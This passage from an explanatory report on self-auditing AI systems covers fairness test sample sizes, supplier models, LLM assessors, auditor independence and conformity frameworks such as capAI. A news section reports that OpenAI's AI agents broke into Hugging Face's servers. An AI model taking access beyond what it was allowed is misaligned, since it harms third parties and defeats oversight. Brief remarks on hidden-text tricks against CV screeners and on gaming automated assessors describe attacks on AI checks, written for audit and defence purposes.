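The program might therefore still fail in up to about 1 per cent of cases. If the chain receives 50,000 applications a year, that would be up to about 500 damaged CVs. Dividing 3 by the number of tests, known as the rule of three, gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate.

| Independent tests, no failures | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
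| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single failure in the 300 tests would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent. To bring it back to 1 per cent, the auditors would need about 475 tests in total, with no second failure.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose the auditors made their 300 CVs from 30 layouts, each with ten different names. If the program loses text because of the layout, all ten copies will pass or fail together. The auditors have then in effect run only 30 tests, and the failure rate could be nearly 10 per cent.

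It also assumes that the auditors drew the cases at random from the population the claim is about, so a limit for supermarket jobs does not apply to nursing posts. Setting a limit for deliberate attacks is even harder, because an applicant who wants to cheat will look for a trick unlike those tested. If the program resists hidden text in all 200 of the company's prepared CVs, the formula gives a limit of 1.5 per cent, but only for tricks like those in the set. Against attackers, 20 quite different tricks may be a better test than 200 versions of the same one.

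Auditors need to choose a sample size for each small group, because a result for all women may hide a problem for some of them. The earlier confidence interval of about 0.80 to 1.01 was for all 1,500 women in the sample of 3,000. Suppose 100 of these women are over 55, and the program shortlists 27 of them. The ratio to the men's rate of 30 per cent is again 0.9, but the interval widens to 0.65 to 1.25, so the auditors cannot tell whether the program treats older women much worse than men or better.

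The auditors could raise the lower end of that interval to 0.8, at the same shortlisting rates, by enlarging the whole random sample to about 24,000 applications or by adding about 1,200 more applications from women over 55. The second option takes much less work, but the auditors must correct for the extra applications when they calculate results for women as a whole. The number needed from a group depends mostly on the shortlisting rates and the precision required, and hardly at all on how common the group is among applicants. If the company cannot find enough applications, the auditors should report that the evidence for that group is insufficient, even if the program passes for women in general.

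An auditor who tests 20 groups should expect about one misleading result, because each 95 per cent interval has a 5 per cent chance of missing the true ratio. The auditor should therefore check any surprising result on fresh applications.

### When the model belongs to a supplier

The supermarket chain cannot inspect the screening program's code or training data. If the software company built the program on another company's language model, it may be unable to inspect that model's code or training data either. Both companies can still audit, but with less evidence, and much of the evidence they can get depends on the terms they agreed before buying.

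Brand and colleagues, who write for government auditors, distinguish between systems that a public body builds and those it procures. For procured systems, their concerns include adequate technical documentation, access to both the supplier's and the public body's datasets, and monitoring after deployment. A private company could negotiate for the same things. The chain should also ask for its own logs, permission to submit large numbers of test applications, and notice of new versions with time to test them before they replace the old one. A supplier's contractual promise that its program is fair is not evidence of fairness, but these clauses give the chain a right to evidence and a remedy if the supplier withholds it.

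Supplier documents can cover the system's history, which the chain cannot test. They may record where the training data came from, who labelled it and which groups the supplier tested. The chain has to treat this as the supplier's account and check what it can. A useful test report includes the version, the date and the size of each group. If the supplier reports a ratio of 0.9 and the chain gets 0.7 on its own applicants with the same method, the supplier should explain the gap, though the cause may be that the two sets of applicants differ. If the supplier regards some material as a trade secret, the two companies could agree on an outside expert to read it and answer specified questions.

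Black-box tests, in which the auditor controls the inputs and sees only the outputs, can replace much of the inside access an audit would otherwise need. The chain can test the program on its own past applications, which may be better evidence about its own hiring than anything the supplier has. It can also submit pairs of CVs that differ in one detail, and rerun the same 500 applications every month. If the scores change by more than the normal variation between runs, something has changed, even if the supplier didn't announce it.

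But black-box testing rarely shows why a program behaves as it does. If applicants from one district get low scores, the chain may not be able to tell whether the program uses the postcode, the names of local schools or something correlated with them. The chain also cannot confirm that the supplier did not train the program on its past applications, and it will probably miss a fault triggered by a phrase nobody thought to try. If a criterion depends on such facts and the supplier will not provide them, the auditors should record that they could not determine conformity. The chain's managers then have to decide whether to use the program anyway, but they should not be able to treat the missing evidence as a pass.

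### Audit tools and automated assessors

Organisations can choose from hundreds of tools, but they help with some parts of an audit much more than others. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, catalogued 390 audit tools and interviewed 35 practitioners from 24 organisations. They found many tools for evaluating systems and managing standards, but far fewer for discovering harms, communicating results or pressing for changes. Practitioners often adapted existing tools or built their own, and they had trouble getting good data. The catalogue stops in September 2023 and consists mostly of English-language tools from Western organisations. Even so, the imbalance suggests that a company that plans its audit around available software will easily calculate a fairness measure but may get little help in working out which harms to look for.

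A tool can also be designed around what assessors need. Von Zahn and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating AI Conformity*, interviewed experts, derived design requirements from their answers and built a prototype for semi-automated assessments of fairness, explainability and performance. Each interview included a thought experiment in which the expert was responsible for a financial company's fraud-detection model and wanted to assess its conformity. The experts complained of a shortage of specialists and of terms such as "explainability" that an auditor might interpret differently from the company. The design lets users configure the assessment for each use, compare conformity with performance and repeat the assessment as data and rules change.

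The researchers then tested the design in five focus groups. Participants in the last two also rated the requirements and principles on a three-point scale, with averages of 2.6 for necessity and 2.3 for how well the prototype implemented them. These ratings suggest that the design makes sense to its likely users, but they don't show whether an auditor with the tool would find more faults than one without it.

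*COMPL-AI Framework* (2024) starts from the law, translating the AI Act's broad requirements into technical ones and linking these to benchmarks, so that a company can assess a language model numerically. None of the models it examined complied fully. The Act does not prescribe these benchmarks, so the results depend as much on how the requirements were translated as on the tests. *Auditing Artificial Intelligence* (Sewandono, 2023), a master's thesis, found that automated monitoring dashboards could cover technical parts of an audit but fell short on human oversight and societal wellbeing.

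Language models can now do some of the reading and judging. The appeal is partly the potential saving in time and money, since published estimates put an assessment under the AI Act at up to two and a half days and €7,500 per system. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) tested how closely ten models agreed with legal experts. Companies rarely publish their technical documentation, so the researchers had a language model write 120 excerpts about fictional high-risk systems, including some for hiring. Each excerpt concerned one article of the Act, and the researchers steered two-thirds of them towards violations. Three people with legal training, and then the ten models, rated each excerpt's probability of compliance from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high).

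The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the median expert on 113 of the 120 excerpts. Its agreement score was 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. However, a one-point difference lowers this score only a sixteenth as much as a four-point difference, and one point may change an auditor's decision to pass or fail.

On average, five of the ten models were more lenient than the experts and five were stricter. The weakest, o3 mini, rated 54 per cent of the excerpts higher than the median expert did and only 2 per cent lower. When the researchers instructed another model, GPT-4o, to be harsh and critical, it became less lenient, but its ratings matched the experts' less well overall. A company that uses a model as an assessor should therefore measure the model's bias on cases that people have already judged, and should not expect a sterner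 prompt to fix it.

AI companies have since released much stronger models, which might score higher. But the experts agreed with each other only moderately. On one excerpt about credit scoring, two of them gave the highest rating and the third gave the lowest. Marino and colleagues attribute some of this disagreement to the lack of court rulings and technical standards under the Act. A model can therefore match the median expert and still be wrong about the law.

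The benchmark also covers only documents, so a model might correctly judge that an excerpt describes adequate human oversight even though the supermarket's recruiters approve every ranking without reading it. Marino and colleagues warn that developers could tailor their documentation to an automated assessor. The software company could do this by accident if it used the same model to improve its documents and then judge them. It would be safer to have the model look for claims that lack evidence and have a person check those claims against the tests and logs.

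## Independence and competence: who inside the organisation may judge

An auditor is independent of the work under audit if they have no responsibility for it, meaning they did not produce it, approve it or manage the people who did. The engineer who trained the screening program and the product manager who decides when to release it are therefore not independent of it. An engineer who has only worked on the software company's payroll product is independent of it, even if she socialises with them.

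An outsider is not always independent. A consultant who helped choose the training data, for example, cannot independently judge whether the data were suitable. Independence also differs from freedom from bias. A payroll engineer who had no part in building a hiring program is independent of it but may still believe that software is always fairer than recruiters. The engineer who trained the program may be completely honest about its faults despite lacking that independence. Organisations make rules about independence because anyone can check it against project records, whereas bias is much harder to detect, even in oneself.

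The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice uses a stricter test. Its safety chapter, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, calls assessors "independent external" only if they have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and are free from its control in reaching conclusions. No employee can meet that definition, so a self-audit report that calls its auditors independent should specify what they are independent of.

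### The self-review threat

Accountants call the danger of judging one's own earlier work the self-review threat, and it exists even when the auditor is honest. Suppose an engineer designed the measure of "comparable qualifications" and counted years of unbroken employment as a qualification. If she later audits the program with it, she will match women who took parental leave with less experienced men. The ratio of shortlisting rates may then look fair even though the program undervalues these women. She probably won't question the measure, because it seemed reasonable to her when she designed it.

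Self-interest is a separate threat. The engineer might notice the problem and keep quiet because her bonus depends on the release date. Schuett (2023) points out in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that the people who develop an advanced model often evaluate it too. They have strong incentives to release it quickly, so they may play down worrying results, consciously or not. Abolishing the bonus would reduce the engineer's self-interest, but she would still be reviewing her own measure.

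Companies can create a self-review threat by accident. An internal auditor might advise the development team on where to set a threshold, then have to audit the program against it six months later. The company should record who advised on each decision and bar those people from judging it while it remains in force. They can still explain the decision to whoever judges it.

### The three lines model

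Large companies often separate these roles using the Institute of Internal Auditors' three lines model. The first line provides the product and is ultimately responsible for managing its risks. The second line gives the first expert support, but also monitors and challenges it. The third line, internal audit, takes no direct part in core operations and reports to the board of directors. According to Schuett, most listed companies have implemented the model, which is particularly popular in finance.

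At the software company, the developers and the product manager form the first line, and the compliance team forms the second. The compliance team can judge whether the program meets the 0.8 threshold, because it did not build the program. But if it chose the threshold, internal audit, not the compliance team, should judge whether 0.8 was a sensible choice.

Internal audit's reporting line to the board helps directors judge what executives tell them. Non-executive directors work part-time and learn about the company mostly from its executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. For example, a chief risk officer might report that the program passed all 12 of its bias tests, and the head of internal audit could add that nine of those tests used the same 300 CVs. In Schuett's account, the chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells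 it how far to trust that report.

If compliance, security, internal audit and outside assessors each send the board separate reports, the directors may tire of reading them and miss a risk that nobody has covered. Companies therefore need to coordinate the work, a practice called combined assurance.

A company can self-audit without an internal audit department, though ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, requires internal audits. Any competent team that is not responsible for the program can examine it. A company that has an internal audit department could let the payroll engineers test the program and have internal audit check that the engineers had enough time, saw everything they asked for and reported what they found.

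### What the auditors need to know

An audit team needs four kinds of competence:

- **Technical.** Someone must recognise that test data leaked into the training set, or that 300 CVs made from 30 layouts amount to only 30 tests.
- **Legal.** Someone must know which duties apply, and where the law is unsettled. In ICAEW's *How to prepare for the EU AI Act's conformity assessments* (2025), the lawyer William Dunning asks whether a business that sorts a batch of CVs with ChatGPT takes on the full set of high-risk requirements, and calls this a big area of uncertainty. An auditor who doesn't know that the question is open might confidently clear the regional manager who does exactly this.
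- **Domain.** Someone who has hired supermarket staff will know that a forklift licence matters in the warehouse and not at the till, and will question a program that rewards it everywhere.
- **Audit method.** Someone must know how to draw a sample, interview people who would rather not talk, trace a claim back to its evidence and write a finding that another person can check.

Few people have all four. Schuett notes a shortage of candidates who know both AI and internal auditing, and suggests that developers train some auditors in AI and some AI specialists in auditing. Engineers may find it harder to change their habits than to learn the techniques. At the same ICAEW event, Tim McGarr of the certification provider BSI said that makers of medical devices have long been used to such scrutiny, but people from purely technological backgrounds have not.

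The skills an audit team needs depend on what it examines. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, distinguish three levels of audit. Audits of a model's behaviour need AI safety specialists, who are scarce. Audits of the surrounding systems, such as access controls and logging, can draw on ordinary IT and security auditing. Audits of governance, including who can stop a release, need few specialised technical tools. A company with experienced IT auditors could therefore start with the logs and release decisions, as long as it does not present the result as a check on how the program ranks people.

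Skilled auditors also need suitable working conditions. Schuett draws on research into internal IT audits, in which the factors that make an audit good include enough time, support from senior management and prompt answers from the people being audited. A company can test whether its audit team is good enough by giving it a copy of the program with ten planted faults. If the team finds only three, its failure to find faults in the real program is weak evidence that there are none.

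### What a firm of ten can do

Suppose the software company had only ten employees, and all five of its engineers worked on the screening program. Nobody there would be both independent of the program and able to understand it.

The engineers could still avoid judging their own parts of the system if the one who wrote the PDF reader and the one who trained the ranking model audited each other's work. They would all want the company to survive, so the firm should limit their discretion as much as possible by fixing the criteria in advance and keeping test scripts that anyone can rerun. The office manager may not understand a confidence interval, but she can check that the criteria were set before the results came in, that the report covers the version customers receive, and that it includes every test the engineers ran.

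For the rest, the firm needs outside help. Gomez and colleagues describe co-sourcing, in which an internal head of audit works with outside specialists, and full outsourcing to another company. They have frontier developers in mind, but a small firm could apply the same principle by buying three days of a specialist's time. It could also exchange engineers with another small firm, although each firm would have a reason to judge the other leniently. If an investor sits on the board without running the business, that investor should choose the specialist and receive the report directly.

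The Code of Practice makes similar allowances for smaller providers of the most capable models. They may give the main responsibility for risk oversight to one member of the board, and the board itself may periodically assess the company's risk management. The concession is reasonable, but the self-review threat returns if the board consists of the founders who built the model.

### The case for insiders and the case against

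The argument for internal auditors begins with access. Auditors can judge only the evidence they see, and employees can often see more than outsiders, including abandoned tests and the messages in which someone decided to abandon them. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that regulators miss a crucial kind of evidence because providers do not have to disclose decisions such as when to stop testing. An internal auditor could attend the meeting where the team makes that decision.

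Access on paper may not mean access in practice, because a manager can obstruct a colleague simply by answering slowly. A contract could also give an outsider the same rights as an employee. But every additional person with access to code or model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, adds a security risk, so companies are likely to limit what outsiders see. Gomez and colleagues expect in-house and co-sourced audits to reduce this risk.

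Insiders also have the advantage of knowing the organisation. They may know that the June release was rushed and that the team always postpones its tests on scanned CVs, while an outsider with only a week may never ask about these things. The advantage shrinks as outsiders learn the business, though long familiarity could also make them less critical.

Supporters also stress timing, since an employee can raise a problem while the design is still easy to change. This is mainly an argument for early audits. A company can also hire an outsider at the design stage, though in practice it is easier to ask a colleague than to negotiate a contract.

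If all these points hold, insiders are well placed to find faults, but they must also be willing to report them. The main objection is that internal auditors will soften unfavourable reports because their pay and promotion depend on managers whom those reports may harm. The usual answer is to have the board appoint the head of internal audit, set their pay and decide on any dismissal. That helps, but Schuett acknowledges that senior managers often find informal ways to influence internal audit. For example, an auditor on a two-year posting may soon need a job from the product manager she is auditing.

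An independent reporting line does not correct assumptions that an auditor shares with her colleagues. If everyone at the company thinks a good applicant is someone past recruiters would have chosen, an auditor from the payroll team probably thinks so too. Even if she can report freely to the board, she might never question that assumption. Bringing in outsiders only partly solves this, because a machine-learning consultant may have learned the same habits at another company. The audit team would do better to include someone with a different view of hiring, such as an adviser who helps people return to work after a long absence.

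These objections matter most when the conclusion is a matter of judgement and a lot of money depends on it. They matter much less for a test that someone else can rerun in an afternoon. A sensible arrangement is for insiders to collect the evidence and run the tests, and for someone with less at stake to judge whether the evidence is good enough.

### Outside auditors in Gujarat

Outside auditors may also have something to lose if the company they audit can decide whether to rehire them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens when auditors no longer depend on the client in this way. They worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants with high pollution potential had to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm that they chose and paid themselves.

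The auditors were qualified, at least on paper. Each team of four had to include people with degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify firms that filed false reports. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, which at most plants was less than the estimated cost of taking the required samples, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

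The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and lasted two years. The researchers randomly placed about half of the plants in a treatment group and changed four things for them:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of the work.
3. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings.
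4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, engineers also repeated readings at a sample of the plants that still chose their own auditors. Auditors had reported 7 per cent of these plants as over the legal limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, but 59 per cent of the repeat readings exceeded that limit. The auditors' figures also clustered suspiciously between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit.

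| Plants | Auditors' particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | Repeat readings at 75–100% of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chose and paid their own auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Had an assigned auditor | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of readings at plants that chose their own auditors falsely showed compliance. The new arrangements cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked in both groups reported higher pollution at the plants where they worked under the new rules, so the change was not simply due to better auditors moving to the treatment group. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group than in the control group, and the dirtiest plants had made most of the reductions.

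Auditors in both groups were external, so being external did not ensure honest reports, and neither did qualifications. The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot establish which mattered most, although other evidence suggests that the accuracy payments helped. Duflo and colleagues also caution that the results may not carry over to other industries or countries. Still, the results persuaded the regulator. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the research network behind the study, reports that Gujarat reformed its system in 2015 and now requires auditors to be assigned at random.

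A company could copy much of this internally. Somebody other than the product manager could pick the auditor, and the money for the audit could come from a central budget. A second engineer could rerun a random fifth of the tests without warning. If an auditor invented five results, the chance of catching at least one would be 67 per cent (1 − 0.8⁵), and with ten it would be 89 per cent. Nobody has tested whether these changes would improve AI audits as much as they improved pollution reports, but rerunning a software test costs far less than sending engineers up a chimney to repeat a pollution reading.

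### Internal audit at frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, have especially strong reasons to want a favourable result. Several have promised to pause development or deployment if their safety measures are inadequate for a model's capabilities. A pause would be extremely expensive, so the people who judge the measures have a strong incentive to find them adequate.

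Schuett argues that these developers should set up an internal audit function, for three main reasons. It could find weaknesses in risk management, for instance by asking why the company tests for some dangerous capabilities and not others, or by attending meetings to see whether staff follow the safety policy or merely tick boxes. It could give the board information that does not come from executives. It could also be a contact for whistleblowers who do not trust their managers but have information too sensitive to publish.

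The first of these depends heavily on people who are hard to recruit. Schuett also concedes that internal audit would add friction and could delay releases by weeks or months, but thinks such delays may benefit the developer as well as the public. More fundamentally, the case for internal audit rests largely on studies from other industries, which link it to stronger controls and better fraud prevention. But a company's accounts are easier to check than whether a model will deceive its testers. When Schuett wrote, no frontier developer appeared to have an internal audit function, so there was no direct evidence of how well one would work.

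The idea has since gained ground. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) includes an internal audit function among its criteria for rating companies. In December 2025, however, Gomez and colleagues still found little evidence that checks on frontier developers went beyond particular technical claims to cover how the companies were run. They favour a permanent head of audit inside the company, along with outside specialists who have different levels of access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions that some developers have internal panels to deliberate on new systems. Such a panel may improve decisions, but one that helps approve a release cannot independently audit that approval.

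### Measure 8.1 of the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice turns much of this into a commitment for developers of models with systemic risk, meaning the potential for large-scale harm such as major accidents or loss of control over the model. The Code is voluntary, but the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's underlying duties since 2 August 2026. Developers may rely on the Code to show that they comply with these duties, although, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), following it does not create a legal presumption of compliance.

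Measure 8.1 separates four responsibilities. Under the Code, a large company is presumed to have fulfilled the measure if it allocates them as follows, in a way appropriate to its risks.

| Responsibility | Task | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Oversee how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk | A board committee or other suitable independent body |
| Ownership | Manage the risks and respond to serious incidents | Executives who run activities such as research or product development, and managers below them |
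| Support and monitoring | Help with and monitor risk management, including risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run those activities |
| Assurance | Tell the board or other independent body whether risk management is adequate | For example, a head of internal audit, with an internal audit function or equivalent and outside assurance as appropriate |

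Ownership, support and assurance correspond closely to the three lines, with oversight above them. The Code is strictest about support and monitoring, where it expressly bars the responsible executive from also running the research or products that create the risk. Measure 8.1 has no such express bar for assurance, and it allows an "equivalent" to an internal audit function without defining one. A company could therefore assign assurance to someone with a senior title but very few staff. Measure 8.2 offers some protection against this, because it requires appropriate staff, money, computing power and access to information for each responsibility.

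The European Commission's guidance on these gaps, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026), concentrates on Measure 8.1, the measure most in need of clarification. It interprets the measure by its wording, its context in related law and its purpose, and compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries. It then sets priorities for developers and provides a detailed checklist. The report also takes account of *effet utile*, the principle that EU rules should have practical effect. On that principle, an assurance role would be hard to defend if its holder could not obtain the information needed to disagree with management.

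### Freedom to report: the OpenAI dismissals

An organisation chart cannot guarantee that people will speak up, so Measure 8.3 asks developers to promote a healthy risk culture. The signs it suggests include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, internal reporting channels that people use, and no retaliation against anyone who gives authorities information they reasonably believe to be true about systemic risks. In July, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had outlined how its safety work fits the Code.

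On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reported both sides for the Associated Press. OpenAI alleged a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied firing them over safety concerns or for speaking out, but did not give further details of the violations.

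The three dismissed researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told he had been dismissed for how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI brought in after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring and, according to the researchers' letter, took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. The three feared that communications about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety within the company.

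The public evidence does not settle who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who annoy it. The non-retaliation example in the Code does not clearly apply either, because it concerns information given to authorities, and METR is not an authority.

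Whatever the answer, colleagues who cannot tell which disclosure led to the three losing their jobs may well disclose less, even where the company would have allowed it. A developer can reduce this risk by writing down what staff may share with an outside evaluator before the evaluator arrives, and by naming someone outside the management chain, perhaps in internal audit, who can rule on doubtful cases the same day. If the developer later wants to dismiss someone whose job includes reporting risks, the board should see the evidence and hear that person's account before the decision takes effect.

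## Shared assessment frameworks and what they add

A conformity assessment framework is a set of rules that different organisations can follow to check whether a system meets stated requirements. So far the software company has written its own rules for the screening program, including the limit of 0.8 on the ratio of women's to men's shortlisting rates. The supermarket chain has to study those rules before it knows what a pass means, and study a different set for the next supplier. A shared framework should spare the chain some of that work and make it harder for the software company to pick rules that suit itself.

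A complete framework has six parts:

- requirements precise enough to check
- a method, such as how to draw the sample and run the tests
- an evidence format, which fixes what the record of each check must contain
- rules on who may assess, for instance nobody who built the program
- a decision rule, which turns the findings into a yes or a no
- follow-up, meaning what happens after a failure and when the next assessment is due

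The decision rule is easy to forget. If a program passes 37 of 40 checks, a manager who wants to release it can say that three failures are not many, and without a rule nobody can prove him wrong. If the framework provides that a failure on any fairness check blocks the declaration, that rule applies whatever the manager thinks.

A framework is a set of rules for assessing something, whereas a management system is something an organisation runs. A list of principles is, at most, a starting point for writing requirements. CEN/CLC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a technical report from the European standards bodies, distinguishes products, processes and management systems as separate objects of assessment, and a result for one does not carry over to another.

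### capAI, stage by stage

*capAI* (Floridi, Holweg and colleagues, 2022) offered a procedure for the AI Act's conformity assessments while the Act was still a proposal. The proposal required providers to assess their systems but gave them little guidance on how. capAI's procedure is based on what it calls ethics-based auditing, which means checking a system or an organisation for consistency with stated principles. A company that uses capAI therefore defines its own values first, then checks the system against both those values and the law.

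The procedure produces three documents. The main one is the internal review protocol, a confidential file of 40 items. Each item contains a statement, lists the evidence to attach and names the person who should answer.

| Stage | Items | Sample check | Evidence | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 9 | Performance criteria exist for the application | Requirements specification | Project manager |
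| Development | 11 | The data are representative, relevant, accurate, traceable and complete | Data impact assessment | Project manager |
| Evaluation | 11 | Tests covered extreme values and protected attributes | Short description of performance | Data scientist |
| Operation | 7 | Users have a way to complain | Short description of the process | Product owner |
| Retirement | 2 | Someone has assessed the risks of decommissioning | Record of those risks | Product owner |

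At the design stage, the software company would write down its limit of 0.8. It would then have to confirm that the program meets its performance criteria in training, in testing and in live use. Floridi and colleagues want the criteria settled before development starts. Other development items cover data protection law and the reasons for choosing a particular model. In the evaluation stage, the team looks for patterns in the program's failures and plans its release. During operation, the product owner watches for drift, such as a change in the kinds of people who apply. At retirement, the company has to decide what happens to the stored CVs and to any other software that relies on the program's scores.

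The protocol is better at prompting people to check their systems than at getting them to prove what they found. For 15 of the 40 items, the evidence is only a short description. For example, "The program performed similarly for men and women" would satisfy the check on protected attributes, but an auditor couldn't verify anything from it.

The choice of respondents is a more serious problem. People responsible for the system answer all 40 items. The project manager answers 15, the product owner 12, the top manager responsible for AI seven and the data scientist six. Floridi and colleagues insist that an audit needs an auditor who is independent of day-to-day management, and they describe how that person should verify the company's claims, but they give the auditor no place in the protocol. A company can fix this by adding two columns, one for a link to the test report and one for the finding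 of someone who did not build the system.

The second document, the summary datasheet, contains the details that the draft Act required for a public EU database. Its 12 entries, none of which is a performance result, include the provider's address, the system's intended purpose, the countries where it is on sale and a copy of the declaration of conformity.

The external scorecard is optional and meant for customers and the public. It has four sections:

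- purpose, which covers what the system is for and how it works
- values, the principles that guided its development
- data, including where the data came from, how the company obtained consent and whether the system uses protected attributes
- governance, which names the person responsible, a contact for complaints and the dates of the last and next reviews

capAI's sample scorecard describes a fictional company's recommender system. It lists fairness among the company's values and discloses that the system uses gender and age. A customer reading it would know whom to complain to, but not whether the system treated women and men differently. Floridi and colleagues suggest adding a numerical risk score but give no formula for it. capAI has no other rule for deciding whether a system passes overall.

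### What the final Act changed

The AI Act kept the part of the earlier draft that matters most to capAI, the internal control procedure. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) confirms that providers of systems for employment, education and most other listed uses follow this procedure, which involves no outside body. It also notes that capAI relies on the earlier draft, so a company that followed capAI exactly today would get several things wrong.

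The test for whether the Act applies has changed since the draft. The draft listed the techniques that counted as AI, including statistical estimation and optimisation, and capAI repeats that list, but the final Act has no such list. The final Act also contains an exemption that capAI could not have covered. A system in a listed area is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A tool that converts CVs to a common file format might qualify, but the screening program would not, because its ranking influences who gets the job.

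The final Act also lowered the maximum fine for breaking the rules on data governance, from €30 million or 6 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover in the draft to €15 million or 3 per cent. It reserves its highest fines, now €35 million or 7 per cent, for prohibited practices. Legislators renamed "users" as "deployers", renumbered many articles and added the system's data and operating logic to the details that a provider must register.

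Floridi and colleagues promised regular updates, but the official record shows the last revision in July 2022, two years before the Act came into force. The same record shows more than 24,000 downloads, but evidence of use is much harder to find. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Assessment*, an undated page, says firms are helping to validate the tool but gives no results. The OECD's *capAI* page, part of a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, has an empty section for use cases.

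The nearest thing to a public trial of capAI is a bachelor's thesis, *CompAI* (Van Schaik, 2023), which turned the procedure into a web application and demonstrated it to one person at each of two companies, the AI consultancy DEUS and the Dutch traffic-management firm BUKO. They scored its usability at 75 and 87.5 out of 100. Neither company audited a system with it, so the scores reflect how easy the software looked to use and do not measure whether capAI finds faults. The DEUS respondent, when asked whether the tool met the company's requirements, said that a legal professional should check.

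capAI is still useful as a reminder of what to examine over a system's life. For the legal steps, an organisation would do better with a newer guide, such as Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou (2025), in *Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act*, who worked from the final text.

### Three other approaches

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out an internal audit for companies to carry out before releasing a system. It is often called SMACTR, after its stages: scoping, mapping, artefact collection, testing and reflection. At the software company, the auditors would first ask what the program is for and which of the company's principles it might breach. They would then map who built and approved each part, and might learn from interviews that nobody remembers choosing the cut-off score. Next they would gather the documents, including a description of the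 training data, and note what was missing. In testing they would try to make the program fail, and rank the failures by likelihood and severity. Finally they would weigh the results against the principles, agree a plan to reduce the risks and write the report.

In the process Raji and colleagues propose, auditors investigate the project, whereas in capAI the people who run the project report on themselves. But the auditors apply the company's own principles, so the audit will be vague if those principles are. Raji and colleagues illustrated the process with hypothetical products, including a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile. The process remains a research proposal, and a company that adopts it has to supply the requirements and the decision rule itself.

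ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management system standard published in 2023, requires internal audits at planned intervals under clause 9.2. The audits must establish whether the management system meets the standard and the organisation's own requirements, and whether people follow it. The organisation has to define each audit's criteria and scope, choose auditors who can be objective and impartial, and report the results to the relevant managers. Another clause requires corrective action when something does not conform. Outside bodies can certify an organisation to the standard, and since 2025 a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set requirements for those bodies.

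This is the closest of the four to a complete framework, but it assesses the organisation rather than its AI system. The software company would have to consider how its program affects applicants, but no clause specifies how equal the shortlisting rates must be. Certification also does not show that the company meets its duties under the AI Act, for which European standards bodies have drawn up a separate quality management standard, EN 18286.

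AI Verify comes closest to testing the AI system itself. Singapore's government launched it as a pilot in 2022, then released the software as open source and set up a foundation to develop it in 2023. A company answers process checks on 11 principles, from transparency to human oversight, and attaches evidence. It also runs technical tests of fairness, robustness and explainability on its own computers, and the software combines the answers and test results in a report. The original tests worked on models that make predictions from tables or images, but could not test large language models. The foundation has since released separate tools for those, and extended the process checks to generative AI in 2025.

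The pairing is valuable because each half can expose a weakness in the other. If the software company confirms that it has a fairness policy and the test then produces a ratio of 0.61, both results appear in the same report. But AI Verify has no pass mark, so the reader has to decide whether 0.61 is acceptable.

| | capAI | Raji and colleagues | ISO/IEC 42001 | AI Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 40 items, with thresholds left to the company | The company's own principles | Detailed, but for the management system | Process checks on 11 principles, no thresholds |
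| Method | Review by life-cycle stage | Five-stage investigation | Planned audit programme | Process checks and software tests |
| Evidence format | Set for each item, often a short description | Set documents at each stage | Documented information, form left open | Standard report |
| Who may assess | Independence urged, but no role in the protocol | Internal auditors separate from developers | Objective and impartial auditors | Anyone, including the developers |
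| Decision rule | None for the whole system | Auditors' judgement | Conformity with each requirement | None |
| Follow-up | Monitoring, complaints and periodic review | Plan to reduce risks | Corrective action and repeat audits | Left to the company |

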